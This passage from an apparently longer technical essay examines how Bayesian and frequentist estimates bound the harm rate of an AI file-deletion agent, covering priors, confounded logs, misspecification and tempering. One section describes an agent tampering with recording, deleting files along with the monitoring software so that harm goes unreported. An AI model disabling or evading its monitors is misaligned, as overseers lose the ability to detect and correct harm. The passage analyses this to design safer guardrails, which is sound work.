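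In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event by splitting it into steps, which requires neither the model's weights nor a straight-line fit. If one prompt in ten reaches a first level of severity, one in ten of those reaches a second, and one in ten of those reaches a third, the third level has a probability of 0.001. The sampler concentrates on prompts that have passed each level, so it can estimate each step's probability from a modest sample. They tested twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for excessively long responses, and sometimes needed only 200 evaluations. However, they build the prompts from random points in another model's vocabulary space, and they warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour happens in real use. The probabilities can be used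 to rank models under the same conditions, but a guardrail can't compare them with its threshold.

### When the rate changes

A bound on $\theta$ applies to the next run only if the next run has the same $\theta$. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another.

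A harm rate estimated from pooled counts can be low even when some types of action are very likely to cause harm. Suppose deletions in private folders never do harm, deletions in shared folders do harm with probability 0.90, and one deletion in 1,000 is in a shared folder. The overall harm rate is 0.0009, so a claim that it is below 0.001 is true. If the company assigns the agent to a team whose folders are all shared, the rate becomes 0.90. Separate counts for each type of folder would prevent the company from applying the pooled rate to that team, but each count needs thousands of runs of its own. For a type of folder with no runs, the upper limit on the harm rate is 1.

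Zhao and colleagues extend their method to systems that move to a new environment. The assessor must also state how confident they are that the new environment is no more dangerous than the old one. In their example, a car has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city, which is enough to support the safety claim there. If the assessor is 99% confident that a second city is no more dangerous, the car needs another 19 million miles without a death in that city. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, more than it needed in the first city. By the same formula, if the file agent has completed 1,731 clean runs in private folders and the assessor is 80% confident that shared folders are no riskier, the agent would need about 2,420 clean runs in shared folders.

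Updates cause the same difficulty. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a review of testing for automated driving, warns that even small software changes can alter behaviour enough to make earlier evidence unrepresentative. Yet the old rate can be a good guess. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) estimated how often a new model would misbehave by generating its responses to a sample of real traffic. These estimates were more accurate than those from deliberately difficult prompts in 6 of 9 categories of forbidden content, but on average no more accurate than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one.

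Runs must also be independent. If the agent's deletions come in batches of ten that all succeed or fail together, 100 clean runs amount to only ten independent ones, and the upper limit is 26% instead of 3%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) adapts conservative Bayesian inference to this case by adding a second unknown, the probability that a run fails if the previous one failed.

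### What an auditor can check

Defenders of counting can accept these limits and still prefer it because an outsider can check the result. An auditor can read the log, confirm the 2,995 deletions, inspect a sample for lost files and redo the one-line calculation. To check the posterior weight of hypothesis C, the same auditor would have to judge whether 0.02 was a reasonable prior and whether the list of hypotheses left out something worse. Schwarzer and Niekum keep their forecaster a straight line for a similar reason, so that it stays simple enough to audit.

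This is an advantage when the people who run the test want the system to pass. But an auditor still has to check what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) forecasts incidents by multiplying each model's failure rate by the expected number of queries, and the comparison between models changes with the definition of failure.

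The auditor also has to decide whether the logged runs resemble the action the agent now proposes. The auditor can tell from the log that all 2,995 deletions were in private folders, but needs some hypothesis about why deletions do harm to judge whether a shared folder is similar enough for the count to apply.

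## How much the prior decides

A clean record in private folders is evidence about shared folders only if we assume something about how similar the two kinds of folder are. In the Bayesian calculation, the prior supplies that assumption.

When the agent has its own record, enough data will correct almost any prior. Diaconis and Freedman (1986) state in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* that, for a yes-or-no outcome with one unknown rate, the posterior closes in on the true rate if and only if the prior gives some probability to every interval around it. In the file example, 11 clean private runs are enough to cancel a tenfold disagreement about the odds of B against A.

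Shared folders are different, because private runs never change the odds between A and C. The average harm probability for a shared folder settles at

$$0.01 + 0.89 \times \frac{P(C)}{P(A)+P(C)}.$$

The original priors give the earlier figure of 0.029. Suppose two engineers both give B a prior of 0.08, but the first gives C 0.03 and the second gives it 0.05, with the rest going to A. Their estimates settle at 0.039 and 0.058. With a threshold of 0.05, the first engineer's check allows shared deletions and the second's blocks them, however many private runs they both see.

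The prior also sets the odds between two interpretations of the data, one in which they describe whether harm happened and one in which they describe only whether harm was recorded. Bengio and colleagues show that these odds stay at their prior values as long as the recording system works.

### Standard priors for a single rate

Even when the agent has a record of past actions, the prior still has some influence on the estimate as long as no harm has occurred. Comparing three common priors for a single harm rate shows how much.

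The uniform prior gives a 99% probability that the action causes harm in more than 1 in 100 runs, which few engineers would believe about an agent they were about to deploy. The Jeffreys prior is the Beta distribution with $u=v=0.5$, which puts more weight near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does. Unlike the uniform prior, it leads to the same conclusions whether the engineers express the risk as a rate or as odds.

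A third prior puts half the probability on a harm rate of exactly zero and spreads the rest uniformly. It allows for the possibility that the action can't do harm at all, perhaps because every deleted file goes to a recovery bin that never fails. After $n$ harmless runs, the probability that harm is possible falls to $1/(n+2)$. If harm is possible, the next run does harm with probability $1/(n+2)$, as under the uniform prior. Multiplying the two gives an average harm probability of $1/(n+2)^2$.

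| Prior | Formula | After 10 harmless runs | After 100 | After 1,000 | Harmless runs needed to reach 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | $1/(n+2)$ | 0.083 | 0.0098 | 0.0010 | 998 |
| Jeffreys | $0.5/(n+1)$ | 0.045 | 0.0050 | 0.0005 | 499 |
| Half at zero | $1/(n+2)^2$ | 0.0069 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 30 |

All three estimates approach zero, but the uniform estimate stays about twice the Jeffreys estimate, and the ratio of the uniform estimate to the third keeps growing. Observed failures bring the estimates together. If ten of 1,000 runs caused harm, the three priors would give 0.0110, 0.0105 and 0.0110. The choice of prior therefore matters most when the harm is too severe to let it happen ten times.

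The third prior also gives the estimate that is most sensitive to a single harmful run. If the agent first causes harm after 1,000 clean runs, the estimate jumps from one in a million to one in 500.

### Description-length priors

All of these priors require someone to choose the hypotheses first. A description-length prior avoids this by giving each hypothesis a weight of $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of its shortest description in a fixed programming language. If no description is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1.

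This prior is attractive because it gives some weight to every hypothesis that a program can express, so it includes C even if nobody thought of C in advance or someone would find it inconvenient. This breadth has a modest effect on average prediction error. Solomonoff's limit on the total error becomes $K\ln 2$ nats, or about 69 nats for a true hypothesis that takes 100 bits to write as a program.

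But someone still has to choose the language. C is longer than A because it needs an exception for shared folders, and the language determines how many extra bits that exception takes. If it takes four, the shared-folder average settles at 0.062, and if it takes five, at 0.037. With a threshold of 0.05, the agent may delete the files only in the five-bit case.

The cautious bound pays a much higher price. Its guarantee requires

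$$\alpha < \delta\,2^{-K}.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, this is about $5\times10^{-5}$ for the exploding bandit, where the hidden vector takes 10 bits to specify, and about $4\times10^{-32}$ for a truth that takes 100 bits. A hundred bits is only about 12 characters of plain text, so a realistic description of a company's file system would need a far smaller $\alpha$.

Even the bandit's $\alpha$ requires a lot of evidence to exclude a vector. If a vector is wrong about one feature, each reward from an action with that feature gives an average of 0.5 nats of evidence against it. Removing the vector from the plausible set takes about 10 nats, or 20 such rewards. About half the actions have the feature, so this would take around 40 steps, but an episode lasts at most 25.

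With 100 bits, the plausible set becomes almost useless. Suppose the truth has half the posterior weight. Take a false hypothesis that copies the truth but adds an exception, under which the proposed action is certain to do harm. If the exception takes $d$ extra bits, the false hypothesis has $2^{-d}$ times the truth's weight, and nothing can change this until somebody tries the action. It is sure to stay in the plausible set if

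$$\tfrac12\,2^{-d} \ge \delta\,2^{-K}, \quad\text{or}\quad d \le K + \log_2\frac{1}{2\delta}.$$

For $K = 100$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the set includes every such exception of up to 103 bits. A 12-character file name takes 96 bits, so for many files the set will contain a hypothesis that deleting that particular file does harm. The cautious bound is then 1 for almost any untried action with a short description.

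One harmless trial wouldn't fix this, because a 20-bit exception that gives the action a 0.5 probability of harm would survive about 83 of them. Brute-force search is also impractical. Bengio and colleagues' bound on the size of the plausible set allows up to about $2\times10^{31}$ hypotheses here, and checking that many at a billion per second would take over 500 trillion years.

### Letting contexts borrow from one another

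A hierarchical prior links contexts without requiring engineers to list every possible exception. It treats each context's harm rate as a draw from a population of rates that is also unknown. Data from one context then shift the estimates for the others, by an amount that depends on how much the contexts seem to differ.

Suppose the agent has deleted files ten times in each of five kinds of folder. No deletion did harm in four of the kinds, but five of the ten did harm in the fifth. The agent now proposes a deletion in a sixth kind. The engineers assume that the harm rates come from a Beta distribution with $u=1$ and with $v$ equal to 1, 9 or 99, and they give these three values equal prior probability. The three distributions have mean harm rates of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01. Four kinds with no harm would be unlikely under the first distribution, and five harmful deletions out of ten would be very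 unlikely under the third, so the middle distribution has a posterior probability of about 99%.

| Kind of folder | A separate uniform prior for each kind | One shared rate with a uniform prior | Hierarchical prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten clean runs | 0.083 | 0.115 | 0.050 |
| Five harmful runs out of ten | 0.50 | 0.115 | 0.30 |
| No runs | 0.50 | 0.115 | 0.10 |

The hierarchical prior uses the records of the other kinds of action to estimate the risk for the untried kind, while accounting for the obvious difference between those records. If the fifth kind had also caused no recorded harm, the estimate for the sixth would have been 0.013.

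This depends on the engineers having no advance reason to single out any kind of folder. If the first five kinds are all private and the sixth is shared, they do have a reason, and the model doesn't account for it. More runs in the same five kinds don't help much either. A million deletions in each would give the five rates almost exactly, but five kinds are still a small sample from the population of folder kinds.

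### Asking experts and language models

Somebody has to supply numbers like C's prior of 0.02. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gets such numbers through the IDEA protocol, in which experts make individual estimates, discuss them as a group and then revise them. Experts who understand both AI development and a particular kind of risk are scarce and expensive, so a workshop report, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), considers language models simulating experts as a possible supplement or replacement.

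The early results are mixed. In a model of ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) found that simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of human experts' on average. But the simulated experts disagreed with one another less than the humans, which may reflect a lack of diversity instead of real agreement. Their estimates of risk also sometimes fell as the AI system became able to do harder tasks, while the human estimates rose steadily.

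Language models are better at giving the direction of an effect than at estimating their own uncertainty. In *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025) asked three models for priors on the causes of heart disease and the strength of concrete. The models got every direction right, but many of their priors were too narrow. For heart disease, each model gave a confident set of priors and a vaguer set, and ranked the confident set higher, although the vaguer set fitted the data better for two of the three models.

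*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models for population statistics with 95% intervals. The intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, and longer reasoning did not consistently help. On questions about American health data, the models' median answer was 18% when the true median was 40%. Hobor and colleagues largely corrected the intervals by widening them based on the models' errors on questions with known answers. That would be hard for rare harms, because few comparable questions have known answers.

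Asking a language model for a prior many times and averaging the answers barely helps. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, found that errors in the suggested priors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rewordings and two companies' models. At a correlation of 0.95, averaging 20 answers reduces the typical error by about 2%, compared with 78% if the errors were independent. An engineer who treats the answers as independent will be far too confident in the result.

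Across 18 further prediction problems, the suggested priors improved the predictions on six and made them worse on four. Zou and Liu recommend using the model's best guess, but using the data to determine how strongly to trust it. In one comparison, this cut the damage from a bad guess to a quarter. But this method can't help with C, because the private runs contain no information about whether a guess for shared folders is good.

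### Priors that more data do not correct

Diaconis and Freedman showed that the prior can lead to the wrong answer even with unlimited data on exactly the right question. If the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, this can happen only when an observation has infinitely many possible outcomes.

In one of their examples, someone repeatedly measures an unknown quantity, with errors that are symmetric around zero but have an unknown distribution. The prior for the quantity is a normal distribution, and the prior for the errors is a Dirichlet process, a standard way of assigning probabilities to whole distributions. The Dirichlet process is centred on a guess at the error distribution, and its concentration parameter sets how many observations that guess is worth. Statisticians had proposed priors of this kind for practical use. Yet for some error distributions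 with three peaks, the Bayesian estimate keeps jumping between two wrong values on either side of the truth, no matter how many measurements are taken. The ordinary mean or median of the measurements would converge to the true value.

*A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* (Linero, 2026) gives an even simpler case. An analyst uses a Dirichlet process to learn a distribution, such as the cost of a lost file, starting from an initial guess. The analyst isn't sure how much to trust the guess, so they also put a prior on the concentration, which controls how much weight the guess gets, just as a hierarchical model puts a prior on how much its contexts differ. A distribution drawn from a Dirichlet process puts all its weight on separate points, so it should produce repeated values, but exact costs on a continuous scale never repeat. Under the model, the absence of repeats is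 evidence for a high concentration, so the posterior gives the guess more weight.

The value the estimate converges to depends on how quickly the prior on the concentration falls off at large values. Suppose a loss above $10,000 counts as harm, the true probability of such a loss is 0.05, and the guess is 0.001. With a half-normal prior, which falls off very quickly, the estimate converges to 0.05. With an exponential prior with a mean of 1, the guess keeps about 32% of the weight however much data is collected, and the estimate converges to 0.034. With a half-Cauchy prior, which falls off slowly, the estimate converges to the guess of 0.001. Linero suggests choosing the concentration by how well the model predicts held-out data.

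A vaguer prior is not necessarily safer. Diaconis and Freedman (1998), in *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression*, studied an outcome that depends on an unlimited list of yes-or-no features, as a file's risk might. Their prior combined models that used the first feature, the first two, and so on. The estimates always converged to the truth when the priors inside each model were normal, but usually failed to when they were flat.

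A real safety check has finite data and finitely many features, so these theorems don't apply to it directly. Diaconis and Freedman expected similar trouble in large finite problems with many unknowns, but did not prove it.

### Subjectivists and their critics

Subjectivists such as de Finetti held that a probability expresses someone's degree of belief and that there is no objectively correct prior. On this view, people who believe their prior should accept whatever posterior Bayes' rule gives them. If the rule fails only for hypotheses to which they assign a total probability of zero, the failure shouldn't worry them. If a counterexample does worry them, the prior they wrote down was not what they believed. *Nonparametric Bayesian Classification* contrasts this response with adding prior weight to the case where the rule fails, which can make the posterior fail in other cases.

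Critics reply that hardly anyone has detailed beliefs about thousands of unknowns. Statisticians usually have a rough idea and choose a convenient formula that matches it. Freedman, in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*, accepted Doob's theorem as completely satisfactory if the truth comes from a known random process. But he argued that anyone who uses a prior only as a convenient way to calculate has to know where it fails. *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models* (2012) adds that a natural-looking prior in many dimensions can assign zero probability to a surprisingly large set of possibilities.

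The critics' argument is stronger for a guardrail than for private decisions, because the team that loses its files never agreed to the engineers' prior and gains nothing from the engineers' consistency.

Diaconis and Freedman agreed on a practical test, the "what if" method, although only Diaconis was a subjectivist. Before using a prior, the analyst invents some data, computes the posterior and checks whether it is believable. The posterior is most sensitive to the prior when the best-fitting hypothesis predicts the data much better than the average over all hypotheses does, so invented data of this kind are the most useful.

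The obvious test of the file agent's prior is to imagine one harmful shared deletion after the ten clean private runs. Hypothesis C fits this record best, and the record's probability under C is about 31 times its average probability over the prior. For the clean runs alone, that ratio is only 1.08. Raising C's prior from 0.02 to 0.03 would raise its posterior from 0.62 to 0.71 with the deletion, but only from 0.022 to 0.032 without it. Engineers who would be nearly certain of C after one such deletion should give it a higher prior now.

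### Using a set of priors

Engineers who can't settle on one prior can calculate the harm probability under every prior they consider reasonable. Conservative Bayesian inference is one version of this, but the set of priors can also be a simple range. For example, they might agree on 0.08 for B but accept anything from 0.002 to 0.05 for C, with A taking the rest. After ten clean private runs, the average harm probability for a private folder is 0.012 whatever they choose for C, while for a shared folder it ranges from 0.014 to 0.060.

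The same method works for a single unknown rate. The engineers could include every Beta prior worth two imaginary runs, with any split between harmful and harmless. After $n$ clean runs, the posterior average lies between 0 and $2/(n+2)$, so the upper end is 0.17 after ten runs and 0.002 after 1,000. For a kind of folder with no runs, the range is 0 to 1. A single average of 0.5 would not show that the engineers have no data on that kind of folder.

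A check that uses the top of the range, 0.060, blocks the shared deletion at a threshold of 0.05. This is much less cautious than using C's own harm probability of 0.90, and it still takes C's low prior into account. But the result depends on the limits of the set, which somebody also has to choose. The engineers can at least use the calculation to narrow their disagreement. In this example, the decision changes when C's prior passes about 0.04, so they only have to agree on whether C is more or less probable than that.

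## How observations bear on harm, and what happens when every hypothesis is wrong

One observation of the right kind can keep a disagreement about the prior from affecting the decision. If somebody deletes files in a shared folder after the ten clean private runs and no harm follows, the average harm probability for a shared folder falls from 0.031 to about 0.014, lower than any number of private runs could bring it. For engineers who accept any prior between 0.002 and 0.05 for C, the estimates ranged from 0.014 to 0.060 before this deletion and range from 0.012 to 0.017 after it, so a threshold of 0.05 now allows the deletion whichever prior they choose.

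This calculation assumes that the run was typical of shared deletions, that the log would have shown any harm, and that the run was independent of the others. A likelihood model has to state such assumptions. If $r$ is what the log shows about harm, the probability of one new log entry under a hypothesis $\tau$ is

$$P_\tau(x,a\mid \text{past})\;\sum_{h\in\{0,1\}} P_\tau(H=h\mid x,a,\text{past})\;P_\tau(r\mid h,x,a,\text{past}).$$

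The factor before the sum describes how people came to take this action in this context. The sum contains the probability that harm happened and the probability that the log shows it. "Past" stands for all earlier entries, which matter whenever runs depend on one another.

Dependence between observations can nearly double an estimate. Suppose one clean-up script emptied all ten private folders at once, and would have lost files either in all of them or in none. The ten entries then count as a single run. Under hypothesis B, the record's probability is now 0.80 instead of 0.107, and the averages rise from 0.012 to 0.022 for a private folder and from 0.031 to 0.041 for a shared one.

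### How people chose the actions

The example has so far ignored that all ten runs were in private folders, because this cancels out of the posterior if the hypotheses agree on how operators choose folders. Suppose instead that half of the company's folders are shared, and that operators pick folders at random under A and B, but under C they know that shared folders are dangerous and never touch them. Ten private folders in a row then have a probability of 1/1,024 under A and B, but 1 under C. With the same log and priors, C's posterior is now 96%, and the average harm probability for a shared folder is 0.86.

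People's choices can also hide a danger completely. Suppose 10% of folders have no backup, a deletion does harm exactly when there is no backup, and operators delete files only after checking that a backup exists. If the log records thousands of deletions but not these checks, it will show no harm, yet an agent that deletes files in every folder will do harm in 10% of them.

The log answers a different question from the one the guardrail asks. Write $u$ for whether a folder has a backup. Among the deletions that operators chose to make, the harm probability is

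$$P(H=1\mid a)=\sum_u P(u\mid a)\,P(H=1\mid a,u),$$

whereas the harm probability if somebody deletes files regardless of $u$ is

$$P(H=1\mid do(a))=\sum_u P(u)\,P(H=1\mid a,u).$$

The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses $do(a)$ to mean that someone intervenes to take the action, rather than observing cases where it happens. Every folder in the log has a backup, so the sum for observed deletions is 0. Only 90% of all folders have one, so the sum for the intervention is 0.10. After 1,000 entries without harm, a uniform prior gives an average harm probability of 0.001, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.003. With more such entries, both figures would fall further below 0.10.

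If the log recorded whether each folder had a backup, the guardrail could treat folders without one as a separate context with no runs. Deleting files in randomly chosen folders would also reveal the danger, but a tenth of those deletions would do harm. Without backup records or random deletions, the engineers can still put bounds on the harm rate if they know what fraction of folders the operators skipped. Deletions are harmless in 90% of folders and their effect in the other 10% is unknown, so the harm rate across all folders lies between 0 and 0.10.

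An agent that learns from such a log can also mistake its own actions for evidence. A network trained on the log will learn that a deletion predicts a backup, because operators delete files only where a backup exists. If the network then chooses a deletion itself and conditions on it as if an operator had made it, it will predict a backup merely because it chose to delete the files. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls these errors delusions and shows that they arise when a hidden factor affects both the actions and the observations in the training data. Correcting them requires treating the network's own actions as interventions, which requires a causal model. The problem largely disappears if the network can observe what the operators knew.

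### Predicting an agent in a new environment

The reasoning that gave a range of 0 to 0.10 for the skipped folders also limits what anyone can infer about an agent's future behaviour. Bellot and colleagues consider an observer who sees an agent's decisions, the circumstances of each decision and the resulting utility, but not the agent's model of the world. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility and is "grounded", meaning its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where the observer watches it.

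In the medical example from earlier, the second drug fixes every patient's blood pressure at a value that 40% of patients had anyway. In the old data, one treatment helps all of those patients and the other helps half. The data don't show how the remaining 60% would respond at the new blood pressure. The average utility of the treatment that looks better is therefore between 0.4 and 1, and that of the other is between 0.2 and 0.8. The difference could be anything from −0.4 to 0.8, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

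Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer can rule out a decision exactly when some alternative is better under every model that fits the data. The observer is more likely to be able to do this if the new condition was already common before the change. Suppose that 1% of the folders the file agent works in are shared, and that deletions in them have always been harmless. If the company then makes every folder shared, the harm rate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.99 without further assumptions.

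Data from several environments can narrow these ranges. If the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, but not how, no behaviour in the old environment rules out any decision in the new one. Knowing how common each blood pressure level is among the new patients helps, but may not be enough. For example, if 90% of them have high blood pressure, the treatment that looks better could still be worse by as much as 0.55, according to the paper's bound.

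Looser assumptions about the agent widen the ranges. If its beliefs can be wrong by up to 0.1 in the probability of any event, the lower limit of −0.4 in the original example falls to about −0.55. If the agent pursues a substitute goal that agrees with the measured one in at least 90% of good outcomes, the lower limit falls to −0.64. If nobody knows how the two goals are related, it falls to −1, the lowest possible value.

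An agent's behaviour also can't show how much counterfactual harm the agent believes it causes. If a treatment has the same survival rate as the two compared earlier, an agent could believe that the treatment harms nobody or that it harms 10% of patients, while making the same decisions and seeing the same outcomes.

These ranges are wide because Bellot and colleagues assume very little about how the world works. The estimate of 0.031 for a shared folder is more precise only because A, B and C each include an assumption about how private and shared folders are related. If all three assumptions are wrong, the extra precision is unjustified.

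### Harm that nobody records

If teams report only half of the files they lose, ten entries without a report have a probability of 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 under B, instead of 0.107, so they are weaker evidence against B. The averages then become 0.016 for a private folder and 0.035 for a shared one. If nobody ever reports a loss, the entries provide no evidence about harm, and the averages stay at their starting values of 0.025 and 0.043.

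The log alone isn't enough to estimate the reporting rate. Ten reports in 1,000 runs fit a harm rate of 1% with full reporting just as well as a harm rate of 10% with one loss in ten reported. To tell these apart, somebody has to examine a random sample of runs independently of the reports. In a sample of 100, they would expect to find one loss in the first case and ten in the second.

An agent could make this problem worse by interfering with the records. Bengio and colleagues analyse this interference using the two hypotheses mentioned earlier, that $H=1$ means harm has occurred and that $H=1$ means the system has recorded harm. While the recording system works, the odds between the two depend only on the prior.

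When recording fails, the data favour the wrong hypothesis. Suppose a deletion destroys a team's files and also the monitoring software that would have reported the loss. If a harm report had probability 0.9 under the "occurred" hypothesis and 0 under the "recorded" hypothesis, then the missing report multiplies the odds in favour of "recorded" by ten, and a second such failure multiplies them by ten again. The engineers would end up nearly certain of a hypothesis under which disabling the monitor makes an action safe.

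The cautious bound can help before recording first fails. Suppose the "occurred" hypothesis has a weight of only 0.01, and disabling the monitor is certain to cause harm under it but has zero probability of harm under the "recorded" hypothesis. The average harm probability is then 0.01, which is below many thresholds, but the cautious bound is 1 if both hypotheses are in the plausible set. Bengio and colleagues show that, until recording fails, both stay in the set with a probability that approaches 1 as $\alpha$ approaches zero. A guardrail could therefore block the first attempt at tampering. This works only if the engineers included a hypothesis under which tampering is harmful, and the assurance doesn't extend past the first failure. A written log has the same weakness, because an entry such as "no files lost" is a claim that may be false.

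### When no hypothesis is right

If every hypothesis on the list assumes that teams report all losses, but teams report only half, every hypothesis is wrong. Statisticians call this misspecification. Bayes' rule still produces a posterior, and the engineers cannot tell from the formula that the posterior has lost its usual meaning.

Bengio and colleagues give an example with a fair coin. Suppose the only two hypotheses are that its probability of heads is 0.6 or 0.4, and both start with equal weight. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Ten more heads than tails therefore gives odds of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, in favour of a false hypothesis.

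Such surpluses are common. The chance that heads or tails is ahead by at least 10 is 37% after 100 tosses and 93% after 10,000. The posterior never settles, because the surplus is a random walk that goes arbitrarily far in both directions. The posterior puts nearly all its probability on 0.6 for a while, then on 0.4, and switches between them infinitely often.

The cautious bound fails here too. If heads stands for harm, the true harm probability is 0.5. A fair coin is certain to produce 18 more tails than heads at some point, which removes the 0.6 hypothesis from the plausible set at $\alpha = 0.0009$ and lowers the bound to 0.40.

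### The closest hypothesis

The posterior keeps switching in the coin example because both hypotheses are equally far from the truth. If one hypothesis is closer than all the others, the posterior usually settles on it. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, prove under certain conditions that the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest relative entropy from the true process. As before, each observation lowers a hypothesis's log-likelihood relative to the true process by that many nats on average, so the hypothesis with the smallest relative entropy gains weight over the others.

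Bengio and colleagues note that their i.i.d. result still holds if the closest hypotheses replace the true one. The check then eventually bounds the harm probability under the closest hypothesis. That probability may be far from the true one, because closeness is measured by relative entropy, which reflects how well a hypothesis predicts all the data, and harm may be a small part of the data.

For example, suppose the log also records how long each deletion takes, and the true harm probability is 0.05. Hypothesis F predicts the times perfectly but gives a harm probability of 0.001. Hypothesis G has the correct harm probability, but its predicted times are off by 0.6 standard deviations. Relative to the true distribution, F's error about harm lowers its log-likelihood by an average of 0.148 nats per run, while G's error about time lowers its by 0.18. With enough data, the posterior therefore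 concentrates on F, even though about 50 of every 1,000 runs are harmful and F predicts only one.

Rare harms have even less influence on the posterior. If the true probability of harm is 0.001 and a hypothesis assigns it 0.00001, the error lowers that hypothesis's expected log-likelihood by only 0.0036 nats per run. The posterior can therefore favor this hypothesis over one that gets the harm probability right but mispredicts the times by less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

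Robotics and game-playing researchers have met the same problem in model-based reinforcement learning, where a program learns to predict its environment and then uses its predictions to choose actions. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces the problem to fitting the model to maximise the likelihood of the data and then using it to maximise reward. The survey *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reports that a model's predictive accuracy often doesn't correlate with the quality of the actions chosen with it.

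Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2018), in *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria*, argue that analysts should choose the measure of closeness themselves, as a subjective part of the analysis, instead of accepting relative entropy by default. The engineers could, for instance, score the hypotheses only on whether each deletion did harm, and G would then score best. But they would throw away other evidence, such as restored backups, that might help them anticipate harms too rare to appear in the log.

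It is possible to defend the ordinary posterior even when every hypothesis is wrong. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026), a review, explains that the posterior is the set of weights $q$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}\big[-\ln P(D\mid\tau)\big]+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,P).$$

The expectation penalises putting weight on hypotheses that predict the data badly, and the relative entropy penalises weights far from the prior $P$. This definition doesn't require any hypothesis to be true, so the posterior remains valid for anyone who agrees that the sum measures what they want. Someone who runs a guardrail has little reason to agree, because the sum counts errors about run times and errors about lost files in the same units.

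### Tempered posteriors

A popular remedy is to make the data count for less. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$, called the learning rate:

$$P_\eta(\tau\mid D)\propto P(\tau)\,P(D\mid\tau)^\eta.$$

With $\eta=1$ this is the usual posterior, and with $\eta=0$ it is the prior. In the sum above, tempering multiplies the penalty for bad predictions by $\eta$.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, showed why this can help. In one test, they fitted 100 data points with polynomials of degree up to 50. About half of the points lay exactly at the origin, and the rest scattered around zero. The correct curve, a flat line, was among the hypotheses and was the closest of them to the true distribution in relative entropy. But every hypothesis assumed the scatter was the same everywhere. The ordinary Bayesian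 average fitted the noise and predicted badly, while a tempered posterior with $\eta$ of about 0.4 predicted well.

The larger experiments had 50 or 100 possible inputs, of which only four mattered. When half of the points were again artificially easy, the ordinary posterior favoured models with many irrelevant inputs, and its error estimates were too low. It recovered only with very large samples, and needed more data with 100 inputs than with 50. With a correct noise model, it did very well in both cases.

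This happens because an average of several wrong hypotheses can predict the data better than any single hypothesis on the list when predictions are scored by log-probability. Such combinations then have a higher likelihood even when their estimates of the curve are worse. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, therefore tests the hypotheses individually. For each candidate $\eta$, it goes through the data in order, computes the tempered posterior from the points so far, and calculates how badly a hypothesis drawn at random from that posterior would predict the next point, on average. It chooses the $\eta$ with the lowest total. When hypotheses make different predictions, one drawn at random does worse, on average, than their averaged prediction, so SafeBayes penalises values of $\eta$ that leave weight on conflicting hypotheses.

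Grünwald and van Ommen admit they chose data that would cause trouble, and they leave open how often real data behave this way. Later work gives less reason to rely on tempering. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, prove that once the posterior has concentrated, the choice of $\eta$ makes almost no difference to predictions. That choice can matter in small samples, but it can't correct a model's poor calibration.

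Choosing $\eta$ is also difficult. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) compared five ways of choosing it in a regression that left out a relevant variable. With SafeBayes and one form of cross-validation (testing on held-out data), $\eta$ settled near a constant as the number of observations, $n$, grew. With another form of cross-validation, it shrank roughly in proportion to $1/n$, so 5,000 observations count for about as much as 100.

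For the file agent, tempering with $\eta = 0.4$ makes ten clean private runs count as four. The average harm probability rises from 0.012 to 0.017 for a private folder, and from 0.031 to 0.035 for a shared one. This correction is sensible if the runs were less informative than the model assumed. But A and C still predict the private runs equally well, so tempering leaves the odds between them unchanged. In the coin example, a surplus of 10 heads gives odds of about 5 to 1 with tempering, instead of 58 to 1, but a surplus of 25 brings the tempered odds back to 58 to 1.

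The engineers can keep the posterior and test how wrong it would have to be to change their decision. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2014) reviews methods that look for the worst case among all models within a given relative entropy of the original. With a threshold of 0.05, the decision to allow a private deletion changes at a distance of 0.034 nats, while the decision about a shared deletion changes at 0.005 nats and is therefore much more fragile. These distances don't show how far the original model is from the truth, and the engineers can't determine that from ten private runs.

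### Can anyone check realizability?

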